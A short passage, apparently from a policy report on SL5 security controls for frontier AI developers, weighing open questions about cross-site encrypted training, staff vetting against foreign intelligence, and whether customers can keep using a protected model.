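A developer also may not be able to train a frontier model under these controls. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encrypted connections between distant sites can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they can't, a developer may have to do all its training at one site. A company that discovered this only after giving the order could have a secure site too small for its next model.

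No one has shown that a private company can vet its staff well enough. A rehearsal can measure how quickly the company completes the vetting interviews, but it can't easily show whether someone who passed works for a foreign intelligence service. If the company needs government help with vetting, the activation time will depend partly on an agency it doesn't control.

The biggest commercial uncertainty is whether customers could keep using a model under SL5. Thiergart still listed this as an open question in 2025. If a developer has to stop selling its best model to protect it, it will lose far more than research speed, and managers will be tempted to wait for stronger evidence even if that leaves too little time for a six-month activation.
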